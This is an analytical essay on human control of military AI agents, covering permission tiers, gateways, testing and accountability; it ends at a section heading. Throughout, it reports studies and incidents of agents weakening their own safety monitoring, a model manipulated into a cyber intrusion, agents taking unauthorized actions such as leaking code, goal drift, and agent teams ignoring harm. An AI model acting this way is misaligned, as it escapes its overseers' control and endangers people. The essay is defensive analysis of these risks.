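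The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill includes rules for military AI as well as autonomous weapons. It largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), whose title names "artificial intelligence capabilities" separately from autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the covered systems would have to let operators supervise and intervene, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft repeats the phrase about human judgment, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it does not say what that judgment would involve.

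Some analysts want to change the definition of an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update. CSIS goes further and proposes that the definition include any agent that can select and engage targets on its own, even if the agent is only the software directing the weapons. This is a sensible extension, since the 2023 definition already depends on the operator's role, not the hardware. But CSIS then adds that the directive would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That far larger class would include an agent that sends fuel to a tank company, so the directive's senior reviewers would have to examine fuel schedules.

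### Where four camps draw the line

In 2023, analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, wanted generative AI to write battle plans but not carry them out. In Breaking Defense's *Beyond ChatGPT*, they described a "cognitive copilot", with a trained person checking every plan. Justin Lynch, who led the group's defense work, worried that an agent sincerely trying to help might misunderstand. Lynch gave the example of Henry II, whose complaint about Thomas Becket led four knights to murder the archbishop.

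The analysts did not consistently apply "write but don't execute", which resembles the engineer's test. They described three levels of use. At the lowest, the AI generates text, and at the next it picks out relevant databases and tools. At the highest, it could direct other AIs to gather missing information or organize supply convoys, under strict controls. Organizing a convoy counts as an action under most of the seven tests. In practice, the analysts distinguished lethal force from everything else, which is why Lynch could say the proposals were "very firmly within 3000.09". One of their reasons also no longer holds. Ylber Bajraktari, a senior adviser there, said the technology for automated execution did not exist, but agents now carry out long tasks without help.

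The Pentagon's current position combines two tests. Its assurance that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets follows the directive, while its broader promise that commanders remain in charge of every decision depends on a person deciding first. As the table suggests, that promise is hard to keep for forwarded alerts and chat messages unless approving a rule in advance counts as a decision. The Pentagon could reasonably say it does, but it would then have to publish, or at least write down, which rules its commanders have approved.

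Annett and Giordano want human control to begin much earlier. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), they propose that designers build in the basic limits, commanders set the mission's boundaries, and supervisors in the field can override or halt the system. Functions that gather intelligence or classify sensor data could have more latitude, while designating a target would need immediate human approval. They accept that this is slower, but argue that the delay allows better judgment.

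Their two essays are hard to reconcile. By 2026 they were warning that software partly determines a decision when it ranks, frames and narrows information before a person sees it. The earlier essay would give most of these functions more latitude. The best way to reconcile the two is probably to put more effort into upstream controls, such as limits on what the software may filter out. This approach works better for a precise rule, like the camera's, than for a request like "anything unusual". They also concede that moving authority upstream spreads it among designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to attribute an outcome to any of them.

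Project Ploughshares is the most skeptical of final human approval as a safeguard. The group warns of agents that need humans "only for a final approval" and questions whether control is meaningful when operators approve targeting decisions whose reasoning they cannot grasp. This is a fair challenge to the Pentagon's promise, but many ordinary command decisions would fail the same test if it were applied generally. Generals approve operations that depend on weather forecasts, for example, though few can follow the physics behind them.

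### If shaping a decision is acting

One test counts a summary as an action if it changes what the commander does. The main objection is that any useful advice could change what forces do, so the test would make all of it action. A weather officer would be acting by predicting fog, and an engineer by calling a bridge weak, and staff would need approval for every remark.

The objection refutes the claim that influence alone makes something an action. It therefore seriously weakens the test drawn from Alberts and Hayes, at least for single outputs, and CSIS's broader wording. But three of the tests don't depend on influence. When the weather officer predicts fog, nothing moves, the officer needs no delegated authority, and nobody hears an order. The assistant's message about Route Blue counts as an action on all three tests.

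Under those three tests alone, the misleading summary counts as mere advice again. The SCHUFA judgment is the best attempt to count it as action without also counting everything else. The Court treated producing a credit score as deciding on the loan because the score settled almost every case. It did not hold that everyone who supplies information to a bank, such as an employer who confirms a salary, is deciding on the loan.

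Forecasts sometimes settle decisions too. If forecast conditions are below a set minimum, the aircraft stay on the ground, and the pilot has little say. In practice, though, someone with authority chose that minimum, wrote it down and can change it. That person is responsible for the grounding, while the forecaster is responsible only for the forecast. In most command posts, nobody has made such a choice about an assistant's ranking, so its influence depends on habit, fatigue and how the screen presents it.

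The distinction between action and advice can be useful without a sharp boundary. Armies plan with the terms "hasty attack" and "deliberate attack", though no exact number of minutes separates the two. Calling something a decision also doesn't mean that a person must approve it first. Treating SCHUFA's credit scores as decisions brought legal conditions and gave applicants a stronger claim to an explanation, but it did not impose a general ban on the scores. A commander could likewise let a morning summary go out without approval, but require the staff to be able to show which reports the assistant left out.

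## Permission tiers for assistants that use tools

A permission tier is a class of actions that share one rule on human approval. For example, a commander might let the assistant send the morning summary without approval but require approval for every drone flight. To assign forwarded alerts to a tier, the staff must decide how much harm a bad alert could do and who, if anyone, should see it before it goes out. They don't have to settle whether forwarding an alert is really an action.

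### From undersea robots to four functions

The idea is much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles from a distance, and how that changes as a computer takes over more of the work. Their report is the source of a ten-level scale that engineers still use. Applied to a request for fuel trucks, the scale runs roughly as follows:

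1. The officer does everything.
2. The computer lists all the ways to get the trucks.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It orders the trucks if the officer approves.
6. It orders them unless the officer objects within a set time.
7. It orders them and then tells the officer.
8. It orders them and tells the officer only if asked.
9. It orders them and tells the officer only if its program calls for that.
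10. It decides and acts without involving the officer at all.

An officer who is paying attention has the final say at both level 5 and level 6, so the difference between them is easy to overlook. If the officer has fallen asleep, the trucks still move at level 6 but not at level 5.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) assigns separate levels of automation to four functions, because a single level can't describe a system that does several jobs: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. An assistant might gather and sort reports unsupervised, suggest a single plan, and have no means of sending an order. The Pentagon's assurances are mostly about selecting and carrying out decisions, while much of the criticism is about acquiring and analysing information, which helps explain why the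 two sides so often fail to address each other's points.

A single scale can also hide that more automation sometimes gives people more control. For example, software that freezes an approved order and highlights every later change automates more of the releaser's work and gives the releaser more control.

### Current proposals

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment without supplying a mechanism for it. Oktenli proposes "runtime authority governance", a software layer that checks whether a machine has authority at the moment it tries to act.

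The proposal responds to three problems. A machine can finish an action before anyone has reviewed it, so Oktenli would make it pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorization doesn't arrive in time. Steps that look harmless one by one can add up to serious harm, so Oktenli would give the machine less freedom as the stakes of its target rise. An enemy can also persuade a model to abandon its restraint. In a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, attackers convinced a model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise, and it carried out most of an intrusion that targeted roughly thirty organizations. Oktenli would therefore put the binding check outside the model. For each request, the machine would then act, hand the matter to a person, hold or abort.

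The layer treats the AI as a black box, which suits units that can't inspect the software they receive. But the article reports no trial of such a layer, and its examples of low-stakes actions are too broad. They include repositioning and collecting more sensor data, which would cover even a high-stakes action such as pointing a fire-control radar at a foreign aircraft.

In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano propose a staged model in which people's duties change as the software gains independence.

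| Level | What the software does | Human role | Main risk | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Overconfidence in the data | Interpret and check the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, shapes plans | Decides, relying on the software | Fewer options, early bias | Question its assumptions |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Oversees and intervenes | Passive watching; machine action comes to seem normal | Intervene at set points, review on a schedule |
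| 4. Conditional | Chooses and acts within a defined mission | Sets limits in advance | Responsibility spreads too thinly | Build in ethical limits and accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself | Sets strategy, away from the action | Escalation, unclear command | Test before use, limit by doctrine |

The model also requires human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a defined threshold, and decision logs that others can audit. Commanders would adjust the level to the mission, with more human involvement in high-risk situations and possibly more autonomy, with safeguards, in urgent ones. The model doesn't resolve the hardest case, when a decision is both risky and urgent, as many in combat are. A level also applies to a whole system, even though an assistant might rank plans, turn a camera and send a message within the same minute.

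The fullest official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on May 1. The guidance tells organizations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before any high-impact action. Designers or operators, never the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. The guidance also says organizations should expand an agent's autonomy in stages and reduce it after failures.

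For actions with moderate stakes, the guidance accepts approval by several agents instead of a person, which is weak protection if the agents run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

The guidance also says that organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, co-wrote the guidance. Less than two months later, the department launched Agent Network, and preparing target options for commanders does not seem low-risk. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave less strict advice, telling organizations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges.

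At least one American command is already working out its tiers. TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control* reported in August that Army agents were doing specialized cyber jobs under supervision. In October Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said that the headquarters was deciding "daily and weekly" what agents should do on their own (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Eubank added that, for now, all of the work has a human in the loop.

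### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below is an illustration, not any military's policy. It uses the brigade at the river as its example, and each tier has an approver, a log entry and an expiry.

| Tier | Staff example | Approver | Log entry | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Search patrol reports from the south crossing | Intelligence officer, once for each source | "0110: opened patrol reports 31–36" | End of the operation |
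| Draft privately | Write a fragmentary order that only the requesting officer can see | Nobody beyond that officer | "0122: draft for operations officer; sources: base order, engineer report" | Unused drafts vanish after 24 hours |
| Place in a release queue | Prepare an urgent ammunition request to division | The releaser, who sends it | "0130: queued. 0141: released by supply officer, text unchanged" | Lapses at 0300 if unreleased |
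| Act reversibly within standing authority | Turn the mast camera to the north road for ten minutes | Operations officer, in advance | "0035: ground sensor triggered, camera turned under rule 4. 0045: camera returned" | End of the watch, unless renewed |
| Act after confirmation | Take the drone off the supply road | Operations officer, each time | "0152: officer confirmed 20 minutes at north crossing, supply road unwatched" | Five minutes after the confirmation |
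| Never | Send a fire order to the guns, or change its own permissions | Nobody in the headquarters | "0203: blocked attempt to change permissions, duty officer alerted" | None; only a higher headquarters can change the rule |

The release queue and the confirmation tier both require a person's consent. The assistant can add messages to the queue but has no tool to send them, so the supply officer sends them, perhaps an hour later. In the confirmation tier, the assistant has a tool to launch the drone, but other software blocks it until the operations officer approves. A fault in that software could therefore let the drone launch without approval, while a fault in the queue would more likely leave a message unsent.

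The expiry times guard against acting on outdated approvals. An officer who approves a drone flight at 0152 knows what is on the road then, but may not know what will be there at 0230.

Some tools need more than one permission tier. The same tool might move a maintenance unit or remove the units screening an attack, so the tier has to depend on the details of the request. Some queries don't belong in the "read" tier, such as one that makes a warship transmit its radar picture, which should need confirmation.

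### When review is worth its cost

Sorting actions this way takes some estimate of what a review achieves. Let *p* be the chance that an action contains an error, *L* the loss if the error goes through, *d* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and *C* the cost of the delay, including the reviewer's time. Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With review it is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + *C*, because some errors still get through and everyone has to wait. Review is worth its cost when

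> *d* × *p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose an assistant drafts a routine evening request for fuel, 2% of its requests contain an error, each error wastes three hours of truck time, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. Review then saves an average of 0.8 × 0.02 × 180, or about 2.9 minutes of truck time per request. If review takes five minutes, and a minute of the reviewer's time counts the same as a minute of the truck's, the staff should let the assistant send the request without review.

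Suppose tonight's request is for three times the usual amount, and one in five such requests is wrong. Review then saves about 29 minutes and is clearly worth it. A sensible rule would be to send requests near the usual amount directly and put unusual ones in the release queue.

Moving the reconnaissance drone is a harder case because the harm from delay changes from hour to hour. In the river example, the right choice of crossing was worth 10 points. Suppose losing a convoy on the unwatched supply road loses 30 points, the assistant has a 10% chance of overlooking one, and the operations officer would catch 70% of such mistakes. Reviewing the move takes four minutes and is worth 0.7 × 0.1 × 30, or 2.1 points.

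| Situation | Value of review | Cost of four minutes' delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy reserve is hours away | 2.1 | 0.4 | Review |
| Enemy reserve is about to reach the fork | 2.1 | 4.0 | Move the drone at once |
| Reserve is hours away, and software checks the convoy schedule first | 0.2 | 0.4 | Move the drone at once |

In the last row, the schedule check cuts the chance of overlooking a convoy to 1%, so the officer has little left to catch. A precise condition written in advance can work better than a person's approval, even when there is time to ask for approval.

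Few staffs will know these numbers, but the formula still shows what the value of an approval depends on. If officers approve without looking, *d* is zero and any delay is wasted. Each new approval also takes attention, which can lower *d* for the others. Where nobody can sensibly estimate the loss, as with alarming a foreign pilot, a staff should require confirmation or forbid the action without using the formula. The formula also leaves out other reasons for requiring a signature, such as establishing who is responsible for an order.

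### Limits in the prompt and limits outside the model

A staff can impose a tier by writing it into the assistant's instructions, such as "Do not move the drone without the operations officer's approval." The model will usually comply, but later input can weaken the instruction's effect. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, until it trained them to do better. A model may also have to interpret the rule, and it could take "good, get eyes on the crossing" as approval. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes incidents that OpenAI reported in October, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

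The alternative is to put the limit in a separate program, often called a gateway, between the model and its tools. If the assistant requests the drone move at 0150, the gateway checks the request against the limit before any tool receives it.

1. The gateway receives the request, which names the drone, the new location and the duration. It ignores any explanation the model has attached.
2. It looks up the rule for that action and finds that the operations officer must confirm.
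3. It searches for a confirmation that carries the officer's digital signature and matches those exact values. It finds none, so it holds the request and alerts the officer.
4. If the officer confirms, the gateway passes the request to the drone platoon. If five minutes go by without an answer, it cancels the request and logs the attempt.

The model's wording can't change the result, because the gateway doesn't act on wording, but it can still influence the officer's judgment. If the confirmation screen displays the assistant's description, "Improve coverage of crossings", the officer may approve the request without noticing that the drone is leaving the supply road. The screen should show the values in the request and where the drone is now.

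The gateway also has to check permissions afresh for every request. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check them only at startup, because an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. The gateway has to check who is asking, too. In one of the guidance's examples, someone outside the IT team tells a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. A clerk with no authority over the drone could likewise move it by asking an assistant that has that authority.

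Instructions in the prompt are still worth writing. They can cover matters that a gateway can't check, such as "say when two reports conflict", and they reduce requests that the gateway would block anyway. But a staff shouldn't rely on them for anything in the bottom two rows of the scheme.

### How tiers fail

Even a well-enforced limit can fail when it applies to one action at a time. Suppose the drone may leave the supply road for up to 20 minutes without confirmation. Nine trips between 2200 and 0200 could each follow the rule and together leave the road unwatched for three of the four hours. Oktenli identifies this problem, but tying autonomy to the stakes of the target doesn't solve it, since each trip is a low-stakes move. A limit on total time away, such as 40 minutes per watch, works better.

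Limits on totals work only for quantities that someone thought to add up. If the assistant turns the camera, the drone and a patrol toward the north in the same hour, each action may be within its own limit even though nobody is left watching the south. OpenAI has built a monitor that reviews an agent's whole run of actions and can pause the agent and alert the user. A staff could use a similar monitor, but it would need instructions to treat coverage of the south as important.

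Helper agents create another gap. Suppose an assistant that can read intelligence, queue messages and turn the camera starts a helper to summarize intercepted enemy messages. If the helper inherits all of those permissions, a hostile sentence in an intercept could cause it to move the camera. The helper should have permission only to read the intercepts, and only until the summary is done. The government guidance would bar agents from delegating without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and a record of who passed it on. Helpers' use also has to count toward the assistant's total limits. Otherwise an assistant with a 40-minute limit could start five helpers and keep the drone away for 200 minutes.

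Adding a tool can undo a careful permission scheme even if nobody changes the rules. If the assistant is allowed to use "all planning tools", a contractor who adds a route planner that can message drivers has widened the assistant's authority. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a fixed list of approved tools and versions. It also warns that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so a badly labeled new tool may be used more than it should be. New combinations need attention as well. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more, one of which might join a tool that reads secret reports to one that posts in an allied chat channel. The safest default is to put every new tool in the "never" tier until a named officer moves it.

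Habit is harder to fix with software. An officer who has confirmed 60 drone moves without a problem will probably confirm the next one at a glance. Annett and Giordano's table lists this passive watching as the main risk at the supervisory level. The staff can measure it by adding a few deliberately faulty requests to the queue and setting the gateway to block them whatever the officer answers. If the officer catches 4 out of 20, *d* is about 20%, and the staff should either ask for fewer confirmations or stop counting them as a safeguard.

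Habit can also change the tiers themselves. After 60 clean confirmations, someone will suggest moving drone flights into standing authority. That may be right, but the record is weaker evidence than it looks. An assistant that makes a mistake on one flight in 20 would still complete 60 flights without a mistake about 5% of the time. And if nobody was really checking, faults may have gone unnoticed. Any headquarters that adjusts its agents' freedom week by week, as Army Cyber Command says it does, needs to know how carefully people reviewed the work used to justify each increase.

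### The case against tight tiers

Officers who have to use these systems in combat may worry instead that the approvals will do more harm than the errors. Waiting times grow faster than the workload. If each confirmation takes an officer two minutes and requests come in at random, 20 requests an hour will wait about two minutes each. At 27 an hour they will wait about nine minutes, and above 30 the officer never catches up. Oktenli shares the concern and argues that slowing machines to human speed gives the advantage to an enemy who won't do the same. The proposal is therefore to build the commander's authority into the system in advance and keep live approval for the gravest actions.

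Lost communications raise a stronger objection. If jamming cuts the drone platoon off from the operations officer, a confirmation rule keeps the drone where it is. Oktenli's principle of failing toward inaction is right for a strike, because an unfired missile can still be fired later. It is much less convincing for a drone watching an empty road while tanks approach the crossings. A standing authority that expires at 0600 causes a similar problem if the radio is dead then.

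A commander can plan for a lost link with a fallback, such as "If the link is down for 15 minutes, the drone may watch the crossings until 0200." But an enemy who learns of the fallback can jam the link to draw the drone away from the road. The fallback should therefore include only actions that the commander would accept even if the enemy chose when they happened.

The objection with the deepest roots in military practice is that armies work by delegation. A commander gives subordinates the intent and expects them to use initiative when the plan breaks down. A battalion that had to ask permission for each move would lose. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, use the phrase "insubordination by algorithm" for an AI system doing something unforeseen that exceeds the commander's intent. A lieutenant whose equally unforeseen action served that intent might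 be decorated for it. Supporters of looser tiers can fairly ask why software should wait for instructions that a good lieutenant wouldn't need.

Commanders also delegate to people by degrees. A new lieutenant gets less freedom than an experienced one, and the commander designates releasers in writing. The commander has also watched the lieutenant work, can ask what they were thinking, and can expect them to worry about the consequences. A lieutenant who misreads the commander's intent misleads one platoon, but the same mistake by an assistant could mislead many more units, since 40 battalions may share it.

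Those differences justify giving the assistant less freedom than an experienced officer over moves like removing the screening force from an attack, but they don't justify making it ask before it turns a camera or sends the usual fuel request. The critics of tight tiers are probably right about such actions, which are frequent, minor and easy to reverse. A staff that has to confirm each one will have less attention left for the drone.

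## What testing can show about keeping within permissions

Permission tiers protect a headquarters only if the assistant keeps to them, and staff need reason to believe it will. The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing for Agent Network, and Richard and colleagues tried to work out how much confidence such testing could justify. They screened 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, extracted 240 test practices, and asked what each one assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists, chosen through personal contacts.

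The paper includes no original tests of military systems. Classified programs may already have solved some of the problems it describes, and test engineers may have working methods that are never published. The paper is therefore good evidence about published test methods but weak evidence about any particular system.

### Claim, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured justification for trusting a system in a particular use. It consists of a claim about what must be true, evidence from testing, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For the brigade's assistant, it might look like this:

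- Claim: the assistant will not move the drone off the supply road without the operations officer's confirmation.
- Evidence: in 1,000 simulated watches, it never did.
- Argument: the simulated watches were like real ones, and the assistant in the command post is the one the testers examined.

Even if the argument holds, the evidence does not rule out failures. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3% (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials). At that rate per watch, a force with 300 such assistants, each working two watches a day, might see nearly two unauthorized drone moves a day.

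Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weakest part of assurance cases for agents. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) gives a similar reason: traditional assurance cases assume that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage every change. One remedy is to make the claim more specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that it name the model version, the tools, the operating conditions and who holds authority, and state which changes would require new tests.

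### What agents do to the argument

According to Richard and colleagues, established test methods depend on eight assumptions, and agents weaken all of them. The four that matter most for permissions are that behavior is bounded, the tools are fixed, the objective is stable and a supervisor can intervene.

Testing a few cases from each group of similar ones works well for a program that converts map coordinates, but an agent chooses a sequence of actions. With ten tools and six calls, there are a million possible sequences, even before counting the values passed to each call. The grouping can also miss the detail that makes a case dangerous, as it did with the maintenance unit and the screening unit.

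A test result covers only the tools the assistant had at the time. Suppose the assistant passes its tests with a read-only connection to an ally's network, and the ally later upgrades the connection to accept requests. Nobody in the brigade has changed anything, but the assistant can now task the ally's sensors, which no test covered. A gateway that allows only the functions on a fixed list would keep the old result valid.

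Testers also judge behavior against a fixed objective, but agents break it into smaller goals and revise them along the way. An assistant told to keep the crossings under observation might conclude that it needs the drone, then that it needs the drone for longer, and finally that the 20-minute limit is an obstacle. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which agents gradually departed from their assigned goals under pressure or over long tasks, but they found no standard criterion for telling this drift from sensible adaptation.

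The problem is easier for permissions than for plans, because a limit can stay fixed while the plan changes. A tester could make the enemy reserve arrive earlier in each trial and count how often the assistant still asks before moving the drone.

### Correct results from forbidden steps

Suppose the assistant correctly reports that the enemy reserve is on the north road. It may have worked this out from patrol reports it was allowed to read, or it may have opened a restricted intelligence file or moved the drone without asking. If a test grades only the answer, the assistant gets full marks in all three cases.

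In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how much this kind of grading misses. They ran three models from 2025 through simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. GPT-5, one of the three, checked the runs, including its own, for broken rules, false statements and ignored requests. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one violation. GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its attempts at the shop tasks, but in only 58% without a violation. The share of tasks it completed in all four attempts fell from 58% to 24% when violations counted as failures.

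Many of these violations were misstatements rather than forbidden actions. In the airline cases that the researchers checked by hand, about a third of GPT-5's violations were actions that broke policy. Some rules also matter much less than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) also found violations in runs with perfect outcome scores, but 449 of 723 instances were cases of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. A headquarters should count unauthorized drone flights separately from minor breaches like these.

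Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested permissions more directly in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They gave four recent models 286 tasks, each with a list of actions the user had not authorized. In one run, the user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posted the user's sensitive code there. Of 6,327 completed runs, 19.1% contained an unauthorized action. Completion rates were uncorrelated with rates of unauthorized action across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and surrounding software.

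In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted in their material (17.6%). Security testing alone would therefore miss much of the problem. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs where they didn't. This difference doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, and in 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked and overstepped, it asked only after the unauthorized action.

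The tasks were short and civilian, and the test software was deliberately designed to allow the forbidden actions. The rates therefore describe what models do when no gateway stops them.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harsher test, with a tempting shortcut in every task. The most capable of the 13 models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, although at least one run succeeded without overstepping on 86% of the tasks analyzed. The researchers kept only tasks on which trial models sometimes took the shortcut, so these are not everyday rates. Stronger models overstepped more, perhaps partly because weaker ones often didn't get far enough to. The most common fault was collecting data that the task didn't need, so an intelligence staff should test the "read" tier as well as the tiers that move things.

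### Small errors over a long chain

A low error rate per step can still produce a high error rate per task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the basic formula. If each step is correct with probability *p*, the chance of getting through *t* steps without an error is

> *p*ᵗ

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. Here it is applied to tool calls, with *p* as the chance that a call is permitted:

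| Calls that are permitted | All permitted in 10 calls | All permitted in 50 calls | All permitted in 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If an assistant keeps within its permissions on 99% of calls, a chain of 100 calls will probably include at least one unpermitted call. If a gateway blocks 95% of unpermitted calls, those that get through make up only 0.05% of all calls, and about 95% of 100-call chains finish without one getting through.

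The assumption that a model can't recover from an error is more reasonable for permission violations than for most mistakes. A model can correct a wrong sum at the next step, but it can't unsend a message to an ally.

The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely in models that answered without reasoning first, though models that reasoned first largely avoided this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independence as a useful starting point, not an established law. It reports that some long runs go well while others derail completely.

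Clustered errors can make a small test misleading. Suppose 5% of 100-call runs contain 20 unpermitted calls each and the rest contain none. On average, one call in 100 is unpermitted, but 95% of runs are clean, compared with 37% if errors at the same rate occurred independently. A staff that tried 20 runs would have about a 36% chance of seeing no unpermitted calls.

### When approval becomes routine

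A supervisor who could stop unpermitted actions would reduce these risks, but Richard and colleagues describe how that safeguard could fail in a hypothetical system that continuously proposes new tasks for units. The number of proposals an officer must check depends on how fast the system produces them, not on how many officers are available. The officer also has the least time to check each proposal when the fighting is heaviest.

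Approval rates are a poor measure of supervision because they rise when the proposals improve and also when officers stop reading them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are faulty. A careful officer who rejects 16 of those and approves the rest has an approval rate of 98.4%, and an inattentive one who rejects 2 has a rate of 99.8%. The rates differ by only 1.4 percentage points, but the inattentive officer approves 14 more faulty proposals.

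Richard and colleagues conclude that near-universal approval effectively gives the system the authority to decide. That goes too far if the proposals are good and the officers do check them. Their advice to record rejections and the reasons for them is sound, but those records won't show faults that nobody noticed. Planting faulty requests would give a better estimate of how often officers miss them.

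They call supervision the largest gap in the evidence but did not assess how to close it. That would require a reliable measure of the system's own performance. It would also require experiments with human operators, which their collection of test practices did not cover. They argue that until criteria for adequate supervision exist, the promise of human oversight "rests on the presence of an operator".

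### Claims that testing could support

Richard and colleagues do not think the public record supports a broad claim about how a whole system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims that testing might support once the methods mature. Four apply directly to permissions, and the examples here are for the brigade's assistant.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
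| The mission is bounded | The assistant schedules one drone and one camera during a river defense | A written list of operating conditions, and test scenarios drawn from all of it | The enemy may create conditions that nobody listed |
| The steps are correct | Confirmation comes before every drone move | A record of every call, and a rule or reviewer to judge the sequence | Review is slow, and some cases are ambiguous |
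| Software enforces the limits | No fire order reaches the guns | Exact rules, and proof or tests that the software blocks violations | "Protect the convoy" is too vague to enforce |
| Variation between runs is known | The drone is away for 10 to 18 minutes in repeated runs | Many runs with the same model, tools and starting memory | A steady average can hide a few extreme runs |

The idea of a bounded mission comes partly from automated driving, where developers state the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle and then test it across that range. Combat is harder to describe in advance, so a claim about one drone at one river is much more realistic than a claim about operations in general.

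Checking sequences by hand would take too long, so a staff may want another model to judge them. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no such judge did well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. So when a model judges permissions, the staff should probably give it the tool calls and the rules, but not the agent's explanation.

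Another of the ten claims is that a correction or withdrawn permission reaches every part of the system in time. If an officer revokes access to the drone at 0200, a helper agent may still be working from an earlier note that the move is approved. Testers can revoke a permission mid-task and time how long the last helper takes to stop acting on it.

Some evidence can come only from use. A staff could keep a frozen copy of the version of the assistant that passed its tests, feed it a sample of live requests, and compare its behavior with that of the assistant in service. Richard and colleagues would also give test evidence an expiry date and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

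Enforced limits make the other claims largely unnecessary for rules that someone can write exactly. If the gateway blocks every drone move that lacks a valid confirmation, for example, the model's habits matter much less. A simple gateway is also easier to test than a model. Testers can send it thousands of requests with missing, expired or mismatched confirmations and check that it blocks them all. But a gateway can't detect a harmful use of permitted actions unless someone has written a rule against it.

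### Teams that check less than one agent

Testing each agent separately may reveal little about how a team of agents behaves. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two models that each complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests. An attacker who combined them got unsafe output 43% of the time.

Teams of agents can also do worse than single agents when there is no attacker. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety target and a cost target that no solution could meet together, so the agents had to choose how far to favor each.

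With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A small gap on one task therefore did not reliably predict a small gap on the other.

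On the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, notice the harm and try to fix it. Those three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on that task but only 16% on the recommender task. Agents often stayed within their assigned parts even when they saw harm that a single agent would have fixed. The whole team could have passed a test of whether each agent kept to its assignment.

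Neither reviews by other agents nor a group chat reliably closed the gap, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't help on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent in charge of the whole system's safety. All five models were Anthropic's, and none of the tasks was military.

A headquarters could similarly have one agent check a complete order against the commander's limits. In the study, the safety lead could edit any file, which would be a very broad permission in a command post. A more cautious agent could hold the order and alert an officer, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test whether that would work as well.

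## Who answers for an order drafted by AI and signed by an officer

Testing makes bad orders less likely but can't rule them out, and when one kills the wrong people, a court or an inquiry has to decide who is to blame. Military law has long dealt with orders that one person writes and another signs. In 1947 and 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb and thirteen other senior German officers in the High Command trial. Some had commanded armies, and others had mainly written orders.

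### Drafters and commanders at Nuremberg

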